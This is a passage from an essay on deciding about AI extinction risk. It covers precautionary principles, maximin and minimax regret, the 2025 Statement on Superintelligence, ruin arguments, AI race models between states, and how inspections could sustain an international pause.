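Maxipok and the break-even formula both require a probability of catastrophe, but people who distrust every such estimate still have to decide what to do. Decision theorists use "risk" for cases where the possible outcomes have known probabilities, and "uncertainty" for cases where the outcomes are known but there are no reliable probabilities. A precautionary principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty when the harm could be serious.

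The precautionary principle has many versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A 1998 meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that might do harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sorts these and many other versions by what they require. Three kinds of rule matter most for AI. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A burden-of-proof rule forbids a dangerous activity until its proponents show that it is safe. An anti-catastrophe principle calls for special precautions against only the very worst outcomes.

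### When maximin makes sense

Maximin needs no probabilities because it compares only worst outcomes. Suppose a cautious option yields either 7 or 6, and a bold one yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the cautious option because 6 is better than 5, even if the bold one has a 99% chance of yielding 15. Few people would defend maximin as a rule for all decisions.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet conditions he adapted from John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities. They must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes that could realistically happen. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance.

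AI comes close to meeting the condition that the probabilities are unknown if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of the risk are too unreliable to guide policy. But people aren't completely ignorant, and a rough range such as Irving's 10% to 90% is enough for B to stop without using maximin. LeCun and Scher would both deny that the probabilities are unknown, for opposite reasons.

Some critics think maximin is unnecessary even under complete ignorance. Greg Bognar argues that people can treat the unknown outcomes as equally likely and then maximise expected value. If the outcomes are extinction and success, each gets a probability of 50%. But adding a third outcome, such as a takeover that leaves people alive, lowers the probability of extinction to 33%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real decisions as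 if their odds were known, as in a casino.

Whether the condition about small gains holds depends on what people hope to get from AI. In Jones's model with γ at 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better for an average American, so the condition roughly holds for wealth. It fails for someone who has cancer and hopes that AI will cure it. Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition as covering outcomes so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Many people would count extinction as such an outcome, but anyone who does has already rejected C's willingness to accept a 30% risk, and maximin adds little to that judgement.

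Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but maximin also requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. A world without superintelligence could still end in an engineered pandemic. If extinction is a realistic outcome of both building superintelligence and abstaining, their worst outcomes are equally bad, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either, even if building makes extinction a thousand times more likely. A defender could reply that the other dangers are too unlikely to count as realistic, but this reply depends on a judgement about probability.

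*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) makes a related complaint about climate ethics. Rawls's conditions belong to a thought experiment with one decision-maker and two well-defined options. Climate policy has many decision-makers, nobody knows in detail what a carbon-free energy system would look like, and the remedies carry risks of their own. Much of this applies to AI, since no single company can choose a world without superintelligence. Stopping is simpler than decarbonizing in one respect, because the world already runs without superintelligence and would have nothing to replace.

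A less severe rule, minimax regret, also takes missed benefits into account. Regret is the difference between what people got and the best they could have got. Suppose success is worth 100, abstaining 70 and extinction 0. If the system would be deadly, the regret from building it is 70. If it would be safe, the regret from abstaining is 30. The rule picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, which here is abstaining. If abstaining were worth only 40, the regrets would be 40 for building and 60 for abstaining, and the rule would favour building. Although minimax regret doesn't require anyone to state a probability, in a choice like this one it always gives the same answer as the break-even formula with a risk of 50%.

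### Making developers prove safety

Regulators usually have to show that an activity is harmful before they can stop it. Under a burden-of-proof rule, the activity's proponents have to show that it is safe. Most defenders of the rule ask only for proof up to some standard, though it is commonly misunderstood as requiring absolute certainty. Alessandra Arcuri points out that the rule also gives companies a reason to investigate safety, which they may prefer not to do when their products count as safe until someone proves otherwise.

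The effect of a precautionary rule depends on what those who bear the burden of proof must show, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). If developers had to show that the risk of extinction was below 10%, many people would find the rule far too lax. If they had to show that it was below 1 in 8 billion, the rule would probably amount to a permanent ban.

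The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists widely agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also strong support, or "buy-in", from the public. People can sign it without thinking that superintelligence would probably be dangerous, as long as they think nobody should build it until its safety is established.

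Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among those behind the call. According to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the signatories included Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute also lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its website later showed about 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

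The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings are possible because a conditional prohibition amounts to a safety requirement if developers can soon meet the conditions, and to a ban if they never can. If superintelligence would by definition be a power that "we could neither understand nor control", as the actor Stephen Fry said, nobody could ever meet the safety condition.

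It is hard to say what would meet this condition, because the statement doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree or how small the remaining risk must be. There is clearly no consensus now that development will be safe, since the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10%. If nine in ten researchers came to believe that the risk was below 1%, B might want to lift the prohibition, while someone who applied the nuclear industry's standards would not. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them, which is a standard that even ordinary tools such as kitchen knives don't meet. Scientists would also have to agree that development "will be done" safely, and they could agree that a safe method exists but doubt that companies would use it.

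Public buy-in is no clearer. In an American poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported development continuing unregulated, as it is now. Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people can oppose unregulated development and still want their country to race, and some of the 95% may have had no opinion. The poll also covers only one country, although everyone would bear the risk.

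*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a possible version of the prohibition, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, but people could keep using existing AI. The limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and they thought it much worse to set the limit too high than too low. They expect the halt to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades, and admit that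 it would mean giving up useful AI and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

### How little probability is enough

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He is responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI is already causing. Price replies that people can do both. He also thinks those who dismiss the risk have the heavier burden of proof, because dismissing a real threat of extinction would be much worse than investigating an unreal one.

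Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in 1986 and killed seven people. Engineers had warned the day before that seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, but their managers gave in to pressure from NASA and overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The people who wanted to launch were working with the much lower figure, which is a good reason not to let AI companies alone judge whether they have met a burden of proof.

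Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk to accept from AI. He doesn't say whether a flight corresponds to one AI system, one year or the whole development of superintelligence. Even so, the limit is a thousand times lower than LeCun's estimate of 0.01%, so that estimate alone would not show that AI meets it.

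One objection is that a low enough bar for precaution would let anyone stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price agrees that this is a reasonable worry in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That reply works against people who think those estimates mean something, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't.

Price's argument supports investigating the danger much better than it supports a ban. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. That is reasonable because a false alarm usually takes up only a few hours of a patient's time. But if a false alarm halted AI progress for decades, many people could die as a result. Sunstein recommends matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might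 justify more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even without proof that the risk is real. They base this duty on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on the right to life, which they say obliges governments to protect people from threats. In their view, existing laws such as the European Union's AI Act don't directly address the risk of extinction.

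Governments may not accept the first step. In 2002 an American official said his government supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal precautionary principle "mythical", "like a unicorn". Even a court that accepted the whole argument would have to decide how strict the regulation must be, since mandatory testing and a worldwide ban are both attempts to reduce the risk. People who might die because regulation delayed a cure also have a right to life.

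### A narrow rule against catastrophe

Sunstein rejects the broad precautionary principle, but in *Laws of Fear* he proposes a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he gives three grounds for special precautions against worst cases: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay precautions that have immediate costs and much later benefits, and some dangers have no reliable probabilities.

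The first two grounds are compatible with using expected value. They are reasons to think that governments will calculate it badly or ignore the result, so a supporter of Jones's models could accept them. Only the lack of reliable probabilities is a reason to use a different rule. The principle is also much less demanding than a general duty to avoid harm, because someone can apply it to extinction and still use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for AI that makes mistakes in hiring or medical advice.

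In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a stricter rule for "ruin", a loss from which there is no recovery. They argue that people misjudge such risks by considering each one alone. A single small risk can look reasonable, but the same reasoning would justify taking it again, and anyone who keeps taking it will eventually be ruined.

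Suppose each round of a gamble has a 99% chance of increasing a player's wealth by 5% and a 1% chance of taking everything, after which the player can't return. On average, each round multiplies wealth by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04. Someone who cares only about average wealth should always play again.

| Rounds played | Average wealth, compared with the start | Chance of not being ruined |
|---|---|---|
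| 1 | 1.04 times | 99% |
| 50 | 7 times | 60.5% |
| 500 | About 260 million times | 0.7% |

The chance of surviving 50 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. After 500 rounds, the average winnings are enormous because fewer than 1% of players have become extremely rich, while the rest have nothing. A large group of players could agree to share their winnings, but humanity has nobody to share with, so it will almost certainly not get the average result.

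This is another reason for a limit like B's 1% to cover all AI systems together. Each of 50 systems could then carry a risk of only about 0.02%. But the example doesn't show that every small risk leads to ruin within a period anyone cares about. At 1 in 10,000, a figure Taleb and colleagues use, ruin becomes more likely than not only after about 6,900 exposures. Repetition also makes ruin almost certain only if the risk persists. If the risk started at 1% and halved each time, the chance of surviving every round would be about 98%. And if the first superintelligence permanently settles whether humanity survives, there may be only one big gamble, and the argument about repetition wouldn't apply.

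Not building superintelligence can also be a repeated gamble. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, extinction becomes more likely than not within about 700 years. Someone who believes that superintelligence would remove those dangers could use the ruin argument to support building it.

Taleb and colleagues have another argument that doesn't depend on repetition. They treat ruin as an infinite loss because it lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But a 1% chance and a 99% chance of an infinite loss have the same infinite expected loss, so the calculation can't show that 1% is better. It also can't compare building AI with abstaining if both could end in extinction. And humanity probably wouldn't have lasted forever anyway, which makes the loss finite, though vast.

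"The Precautionary Principle", by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, avoids some absurd results by restricting its rule to harm that could spread across the world and be irreversible. It would leave nuclear energy to ordinary risk management, since its harm is comparatively limited, but calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops. Sunstein, by contrast, uses genetically modified food as an example of how precautions can create dangers of their own. So even people who agree on a special rule for ruin need to settle which technologies could cause it.

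### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein objects to a strong precautionary principle mainly because it forbids regulation, inaction and "every step in between". A rule to prevent any possible threat to life, even if the evidence is speculative and prevention is expensive, would forbid building superintelligence because it might kill everyone. The rule would also forbid a ban, because people might die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the dangers. For instance, they mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, so they notice the people AI might kill and forget those it might save.

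Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the version he attacks. The economist Alan Randall points out that most precautionary principles apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. That is a fair answer, but someone has to show that the dangers are unequal in this case.

One approach is to require proportionality. In the philosopher Daniel Steel's version, a precautionary rule must not forbid the precaution it recommends, and people must choose the cheapest precaution that passes this test. Suppose the rule is to prevent anything that might conceivably cause extinction. It would forbid a ban on superintelligence, since the ban might conceivably leave people defenceless against an engineered plague. Steel would then raise the standard of evidence until the rule no longer forbids its own remedy. If the rule covered only dangers with a well-understood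 mechanism and serious expert support, it might still cover the danger from superintelligence but not the danger of being without it. But deciding whether it does requires comparing how likely the two dangers are, and choosing the cheapest precaution requires estimating costs.

Steel also looked at past cases in which critics accused regulators of excessive precaution. Often regulators had imposed no rules, or only mild ones, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Long delays in dealing with real dangers had done far more harm. This is decent evidence that governments usually act too late on pollution and chemicals. It is less relevant to a halt to AI progress, which would cost far more than a warning label.

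Another reply is that a feared harm must be plausible before it justifies precautions. Jeroen Hopster says that all scholars of the subject seem to agree on this. This requirement excludes invented threats, and might exclude some fears about a world without superintelligence. David Resnik, another philosopher, judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power, and says that a threat can be plausible even if it is almost impossible. By his definition, AI takeover probably counts as plausible, but so do many disasters that superintelligence might prevent. A stricter test would exclude more of them, but it would have to be based on how probable they are.

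The precautionary rule that best suits AI is to prefer choices that people can reverse, since they could end a pause in AI development but could not undo extinction. When regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, Sunstein recommends paying for an "option" to prevent it later (*Irreversible and Catastrophic*, 2006).

A simple example shows how to calculate the value of such an option. Suppose again that success is worth 100, abstaining 70 and extinction 0, and that the risk is 10%. Launching now is worth 90. If a year of research would reveal for certain whether the system is deadly, people could launch it if it is safe and abstain if it isn't. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97, before subtracting the loss from the delay. The option is therefore worth 7, and waiting makes sense if the loss from a year's delay is smaller than that. If the research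 would detect only half of all deadly systems, the option is worth 3.5. If the research is perfect but the risk is 1%, it is worth 0.7. Reversibility is a good reason to wait, but its strength depends on the probability of disaster, what people expect to learn and how much they would lose by waiting.

Delay also has some irreversible effects. Sunstein observes in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, and that sense covers the deaths that occur during a pause. Unlike extinction, these deaths leave survivors who can change the policy. But a government that expects a rival to overtake it during a pause may doubt that it could reverse its decision to pause.

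## Giving up national advantage

A government that expects a rival to overtake it may keep building AI even if it would prefer that everyone stop. If the rival reasons the same way, two governments that both want their people to survive will run a larger risk than either would choose. How much risk each accepts depends on how bad it thinks coming second would be.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses only its level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

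A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

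In the simplest version, none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But its AI is now more dangerous if it does win, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

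s = µ/(e × n),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, a µ of 2 and an e of 1, safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases, all with a µ of 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
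| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams makes disaster less likely, and more teams usually make it more likely. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

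Knowing how strong they and their rivals are can lead teams to cut safety. A team that knows it is weak loses little by doing so, because it would seldom win otherwise, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who played a simplified race also chose unsafe development when they fell behind. None of them thought they might die, so the experiment is weak evidence about how governments would behave.

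*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster. In the model, the firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. Keeping to a slower pace is harder when they don't know each other's capabilities.

### What second place is worth

In an invented example, leading is worth 1 to a country, lagging is worth v, and extinction is worth 0. A rival is already racing. If the country holds back, it will lag, and there is a 10% risk of extinction, so holding back is worth 0.9v. If it joins in, the risk rises to 20%, and it has an even chance of leading. Joining therefore pays when

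0.8 × (1 + v)/2 > 0.9v, and so v < 0.8.

If v is 0.5, joining is worth more than holding back (0.6 versus 0.45). If v is 0.9, holding back is worth more (0.81 versus 0.76). Two advisers could agree on every probability here and still give opposite advice, because one thinks second place is tolerable and the other doesn't.

The rival faces the same choice. Suppose the risk is 2% if both hold back, with an even chance of leading, and that a country racing alone is certain to lead. If v is 0.5, the first country's results are:

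| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.735 | 0.45 |
| Country races | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.6, although they would each get 0.735 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If v is 0.9, each country does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so neither needs a treaty to stop it from racing.

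Once a rival is racing, the case for joining depends on how much joining would reduce the chance of survival. Let r be the chance of survival if the country joins, divided by the chance if it holds back. Joining is the better choice when v < r/(2 − r). In the example, r is 0.8/0.9, which gives the limit of 0.8. Now suppose the risk of extinction is 90% if the rival races alone and 95% if both race. Then r is 0.5, and joining is still better if v is below a third. So a government could believe that the race will probably kill everyone and still have a reason to join it. To change its mind, critics would have to show that joining makes survival much less likely or that second place is bearable.

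### The case for staying ahead

American leaders mostly argue that second place would be very bad. Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026 that he wanted to keep the lead over China "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that he opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". But Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reported that Johnson also wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". He seems to accept that AI is dangerous but to think that losing to China would be worse.

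Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, disputes the danger itself. He described the extinction warnings as little more than fear of data centers and change, expressed in well-crafted tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. He expects market competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government to deal with the risks. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, the source of some of the warnings, after labelling the company a supply chain risk. The dispute is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat, though it doesn't show that he is wrong. Even if he were persuaded that the risk was 10%, he might keep the same policy by adopting Johnson's argument.

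None of these remarks explains why second place would be so terrible, but there is a stronger security argument. Nuclear weapons now protect a weaker country from conquest. Superintelligence might find and destroy that country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The leading country could then dictate terms to everyone else. If it were a dictatorship, it could use AI to watch and manipulate people so thoroughly that nobody could ever overthrow it. Permanent tyranny over the whole world could itself be an existential catastrophe, so even a follower of maxipok might accept some risk of extinction to prevent it.

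Holding back would also leave much of the extinction risk in place, because the rival would carry on, perhaps with less care. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to spend extra time on alignment. If that made AI safer than it would be in the rival's hands, joining the race would lower the risk of extinction. In the example, r would then be above 1, and joining would be worthwhile for anyone who preferred leading to lagging.

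This argument can justify accepting an enormous risk. If second place is as bad as extinction, joining the race is worthwhile unless it makes extinction certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Armstrong and colleagues excluded teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but some governments might have that preference.

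### A race that everyone could lose

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing exposes the United States to three dangers: China might win, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. In the last case neither country wins, since the AI would dominate both. In the example, this outcome is already worth zero to each side, so pointing it out doesn't settle whether to race. But officials who talk only about China or America winning leave out this possibility.

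They accept that permanent totalitarian rule is a reasonable fear but doubt that racing would prevent it. An American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. China might also attack before the United States built superintelligence, or a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, might turn into a war. Aschenbrenner's plan also works only if the leading country uses its lead to work on safety, and the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

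Second place may not be as bad as the security case suggests. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent opponent. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If either is right, v could be much closer to 1 than to 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that racing also leaves less time for safety research at each level of AI capability. This lowers r, which makes joining less attractive. They also co-wrote the paper with Rendall, so the two papers' judgements aren't independent.

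It isn't clear that China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They also note that the United States has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, which would be strange if the two countries were racing for survival. But the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. In the table above, if China is holding back, the United States could get 0.9 instead of 0.735 by racing. If that provoked China into racing too, both would end up with 0.6.

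### How China has responded

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Beijing described the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. He could have been objecting to Amodei's view of China at least as easily as to a slowdown.

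China would have a reason to distrust such a proposal even if Amodei had been more polite, because a simultaneous halt keeps the leader in front. Suppose China thinks it has an even chance of winning a race but only a one-in-five chance of ending up ahead after a halt. If v is 0.5, the halt is worth 0.98 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.588, slightly less than the 0.6 from racing. China could then refuse the halt even if it agreed that racing was ten times as likely to kill everyone. If China thought its chance of winning the race was also one in five, racing would be worth only 0.48, and China should accept the halt.

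Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt and was looking for encouraging signs, collects their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). These include one about making sure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments" and a 2025 speech by Premier Li Qiang supporting a global framework. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for a "symphony of global cooperation" on AI (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). A Chinese defence ministry spokesman has warned that the world of *The Terminator* "could one day come true", but he was criticising the American military's use of AI (TRT World, *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*). None of these statements commits China to slowing down its own companies.

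### What inspectors could achieve

Some countries might keep to a halt without much inspection. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner has raced. Its formulas can be converted to the scale used above for equally capable states that are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. If v is below about 0.61, racing is the only stable outcome. If v is above about 0.90, each state will pause whatever the other does. Between those values, each will pause if it expects the other to, and race otherwise. Inspectors could help a lot in this middle range, because neither side wants to cheat and each only needs reassurance about the other.

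Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to governments' self-interest than people assume, because fear of losing control is growing. Their evidence is mostly expert statements, American polls and new government institutes. Little of it shows how Chinese leaders value second place in AI.

When each side wants to cheat, inspections have to make cheating unattractive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a case where the outcome is worth 2.5 to each country if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does, it restarts its own program and the cheater gets 1.0. If the probability of discovery is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is less than 2.5 when q is above about 32%. So inspectors can deter cheating without being able to catch most of it. But a country that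 cheated at that level of inspection would still succeed about 68% of the time, which wouldn't reassure a government that fears permanent domination.

Inspection also gets harder as a pause goes on, because countries keep adding computing power. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level where the leader stopped if it began at the start of the pause, but less than six if it began two years in. Inspectors then have less time to find the work, so deterrence costs more, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the pause is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these limits aren't forecasts.

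In the same model, a leader could slow down alone for a while. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months after the leader stops. A one-year pause by the leader alone lowers the simulated risk of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as far as a one-year pause by both (27%). These results assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. For a two-year mutual pause, the risk is 7% with that assumption and 79% without it.

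Inspectors would have to check AI research as well as computer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments that don't trust each other could enforce limits on research, including research into training methods that would help people evade inspection. Letting foreign inspectors in may also expose military secrets. Gan leaves this risk out of the model but cites an argument that it helps explain why arms control is rare.

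### When only one side is afraid

Verification can show whether a rival has stopped but can't make it want to. In Gan's model, both countries put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. If one government instead thinks the risk is always zero, and nothing else changes, it values a mutual pause at 2.8, a mutual race at 2.2 and undetected cheating at 4.2. Inspectors would have to catch it 70% of the time to deter it from cheating, and it would pay for less than a quarter of the monitoring this requires. The worried government couldn't save the agreement by paying for all the monitoring, because even its own share would cost more than it gains from the pause.

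Smith argues that people who want a slowdown need to truly frighten both sceptics and China. That would help, but a warning from the country in the lead is easy to dismiss as a trick to keep its lead. Researchers in both countries could work on safety together and see the same results. Rendall and colleagues think this collaboration might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail, and it would make whoever finishes first more likely to know how to align the system.

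Governments can also make coming second less bad, for instance by promising to share the benefits of superintelligence. In the worked example, a government that sees no danger at all gains (1 − v)/2 by joining a race. This gain is 0.25 if v is 0.5, but only 0.05 if v is 0.9. The expense of racing might then be enough to deter the government. But the promise would have to be believable, and a country that had built superintelligence might no longer need anything from the countries it had promised to share with.

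## What a bare agreement on survival can decide

A shared wish to survive might settle some smaller questions between two governments, but it doesn't settle whether they should race to superintelligence. People who disagree deeply about religion and justice manage to live under the same laws, and scholars who study how they do this have distinguished several kinds of agreement.

### Three kinds of agreement

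Cass Sunstein calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people reach it without sharing a full theory behind it. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) concentrates on agreements about particular outcomes. People in a legal dispute often agree on the result, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Similarly, three neighbours might all want a lower speed limit outside a school, one for the children's safety, one for the quiet and one for the value of her house. If they first had to agree on which reason matters most, they might never get the speed limit.

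People can also agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples. Such principles help people write a constitution together, but two supporters of free speech may still disagree about whether it protects flag burning.

The philosopher John Rawls described a deeper kind of agreement, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral or religious doctrines each find reasons within their own doctrine to accept the same principles of justice. Because they think the principles are right, they would keep to them even if they became strong enough to impose their doctrine on everyone else.

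A modus vivendi is more like a truce, which each side keeps only while it suits them. If Catholics and Protestants tolerate each other only because neither could win a war, toleration ends when one side could win. Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, thought an arrangement based only on self-interest or group interest could not be stable, because it depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, replies that Rawls had too narrow a view of self-interest, which can also lead people to restrain themselves and cooperate.

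The agreement on survival is mostly agreement on a principle, not on how to apply it. It has one strength of Rawls's overlapping consensus, since a parent, a utilitarian and a devout Christian can each sincerely accept it for their own reasons, and none of them would drop it if China overtook the United States. But unlike Rawls's principles, which are specific enough to help people judge a constitution, "avoid extinction" is too general to help anyone judge a training run. A pause between rival countries would be closer to a modus vivendi, which would last as long as each country thought it was better off than in a race.

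Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* opens with John Stuart Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends. The AI debate is nearly the reverse, since people agree on the very general end of survival but disagree about secondary ones, such as whether to slow AI development.

### The case that the goal decides nothing

A sceptic can argue that the agreement is useless for policy:

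1. A goal guides action only when people combine it with a probability (how likely each option is to defeat the goal), a limit (how much of that risk is acceptable) and a price (what they will give up to reduce it).
2. The people who agree on survival share none of these.
3. So their agreement selects no policy.

The first premise is true of most goals. A traveller who wants to catch a plane can't decide when to leave home from that goal alone. The decision also depends on the traffic, how bad it would be to miss the flight, and how much the traveller hates waiting at airports. The second premise has plenty of evidence too. LeCun and Hubinger disagree widely about the probability, and B and C, the invented pair who agree on it, have limits of 1% and 30%.

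But both premises are a little too strong. The traveller should check whether the flight is delayed before leaving, whatever the traffic is like, because checking takes a few seconds and might change the plan. If a precaution takes very little effort, people may only need to agree that it helps in order to choose it. A, B and C also partly agree on how much risk to accept. All three would stop at a risk of 40% and go ahead at 0.5%, so they disagree about what to do only when the risk is between 1% and 30%.

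The sceptic's conclusion therefore holds for policies that depend on points the parties disagree about. It may fail for measures that require little sacrifice, or that produce evidence strong enough to move everyone's estimate of the risk out of the disputed range.

### Starting from the measures

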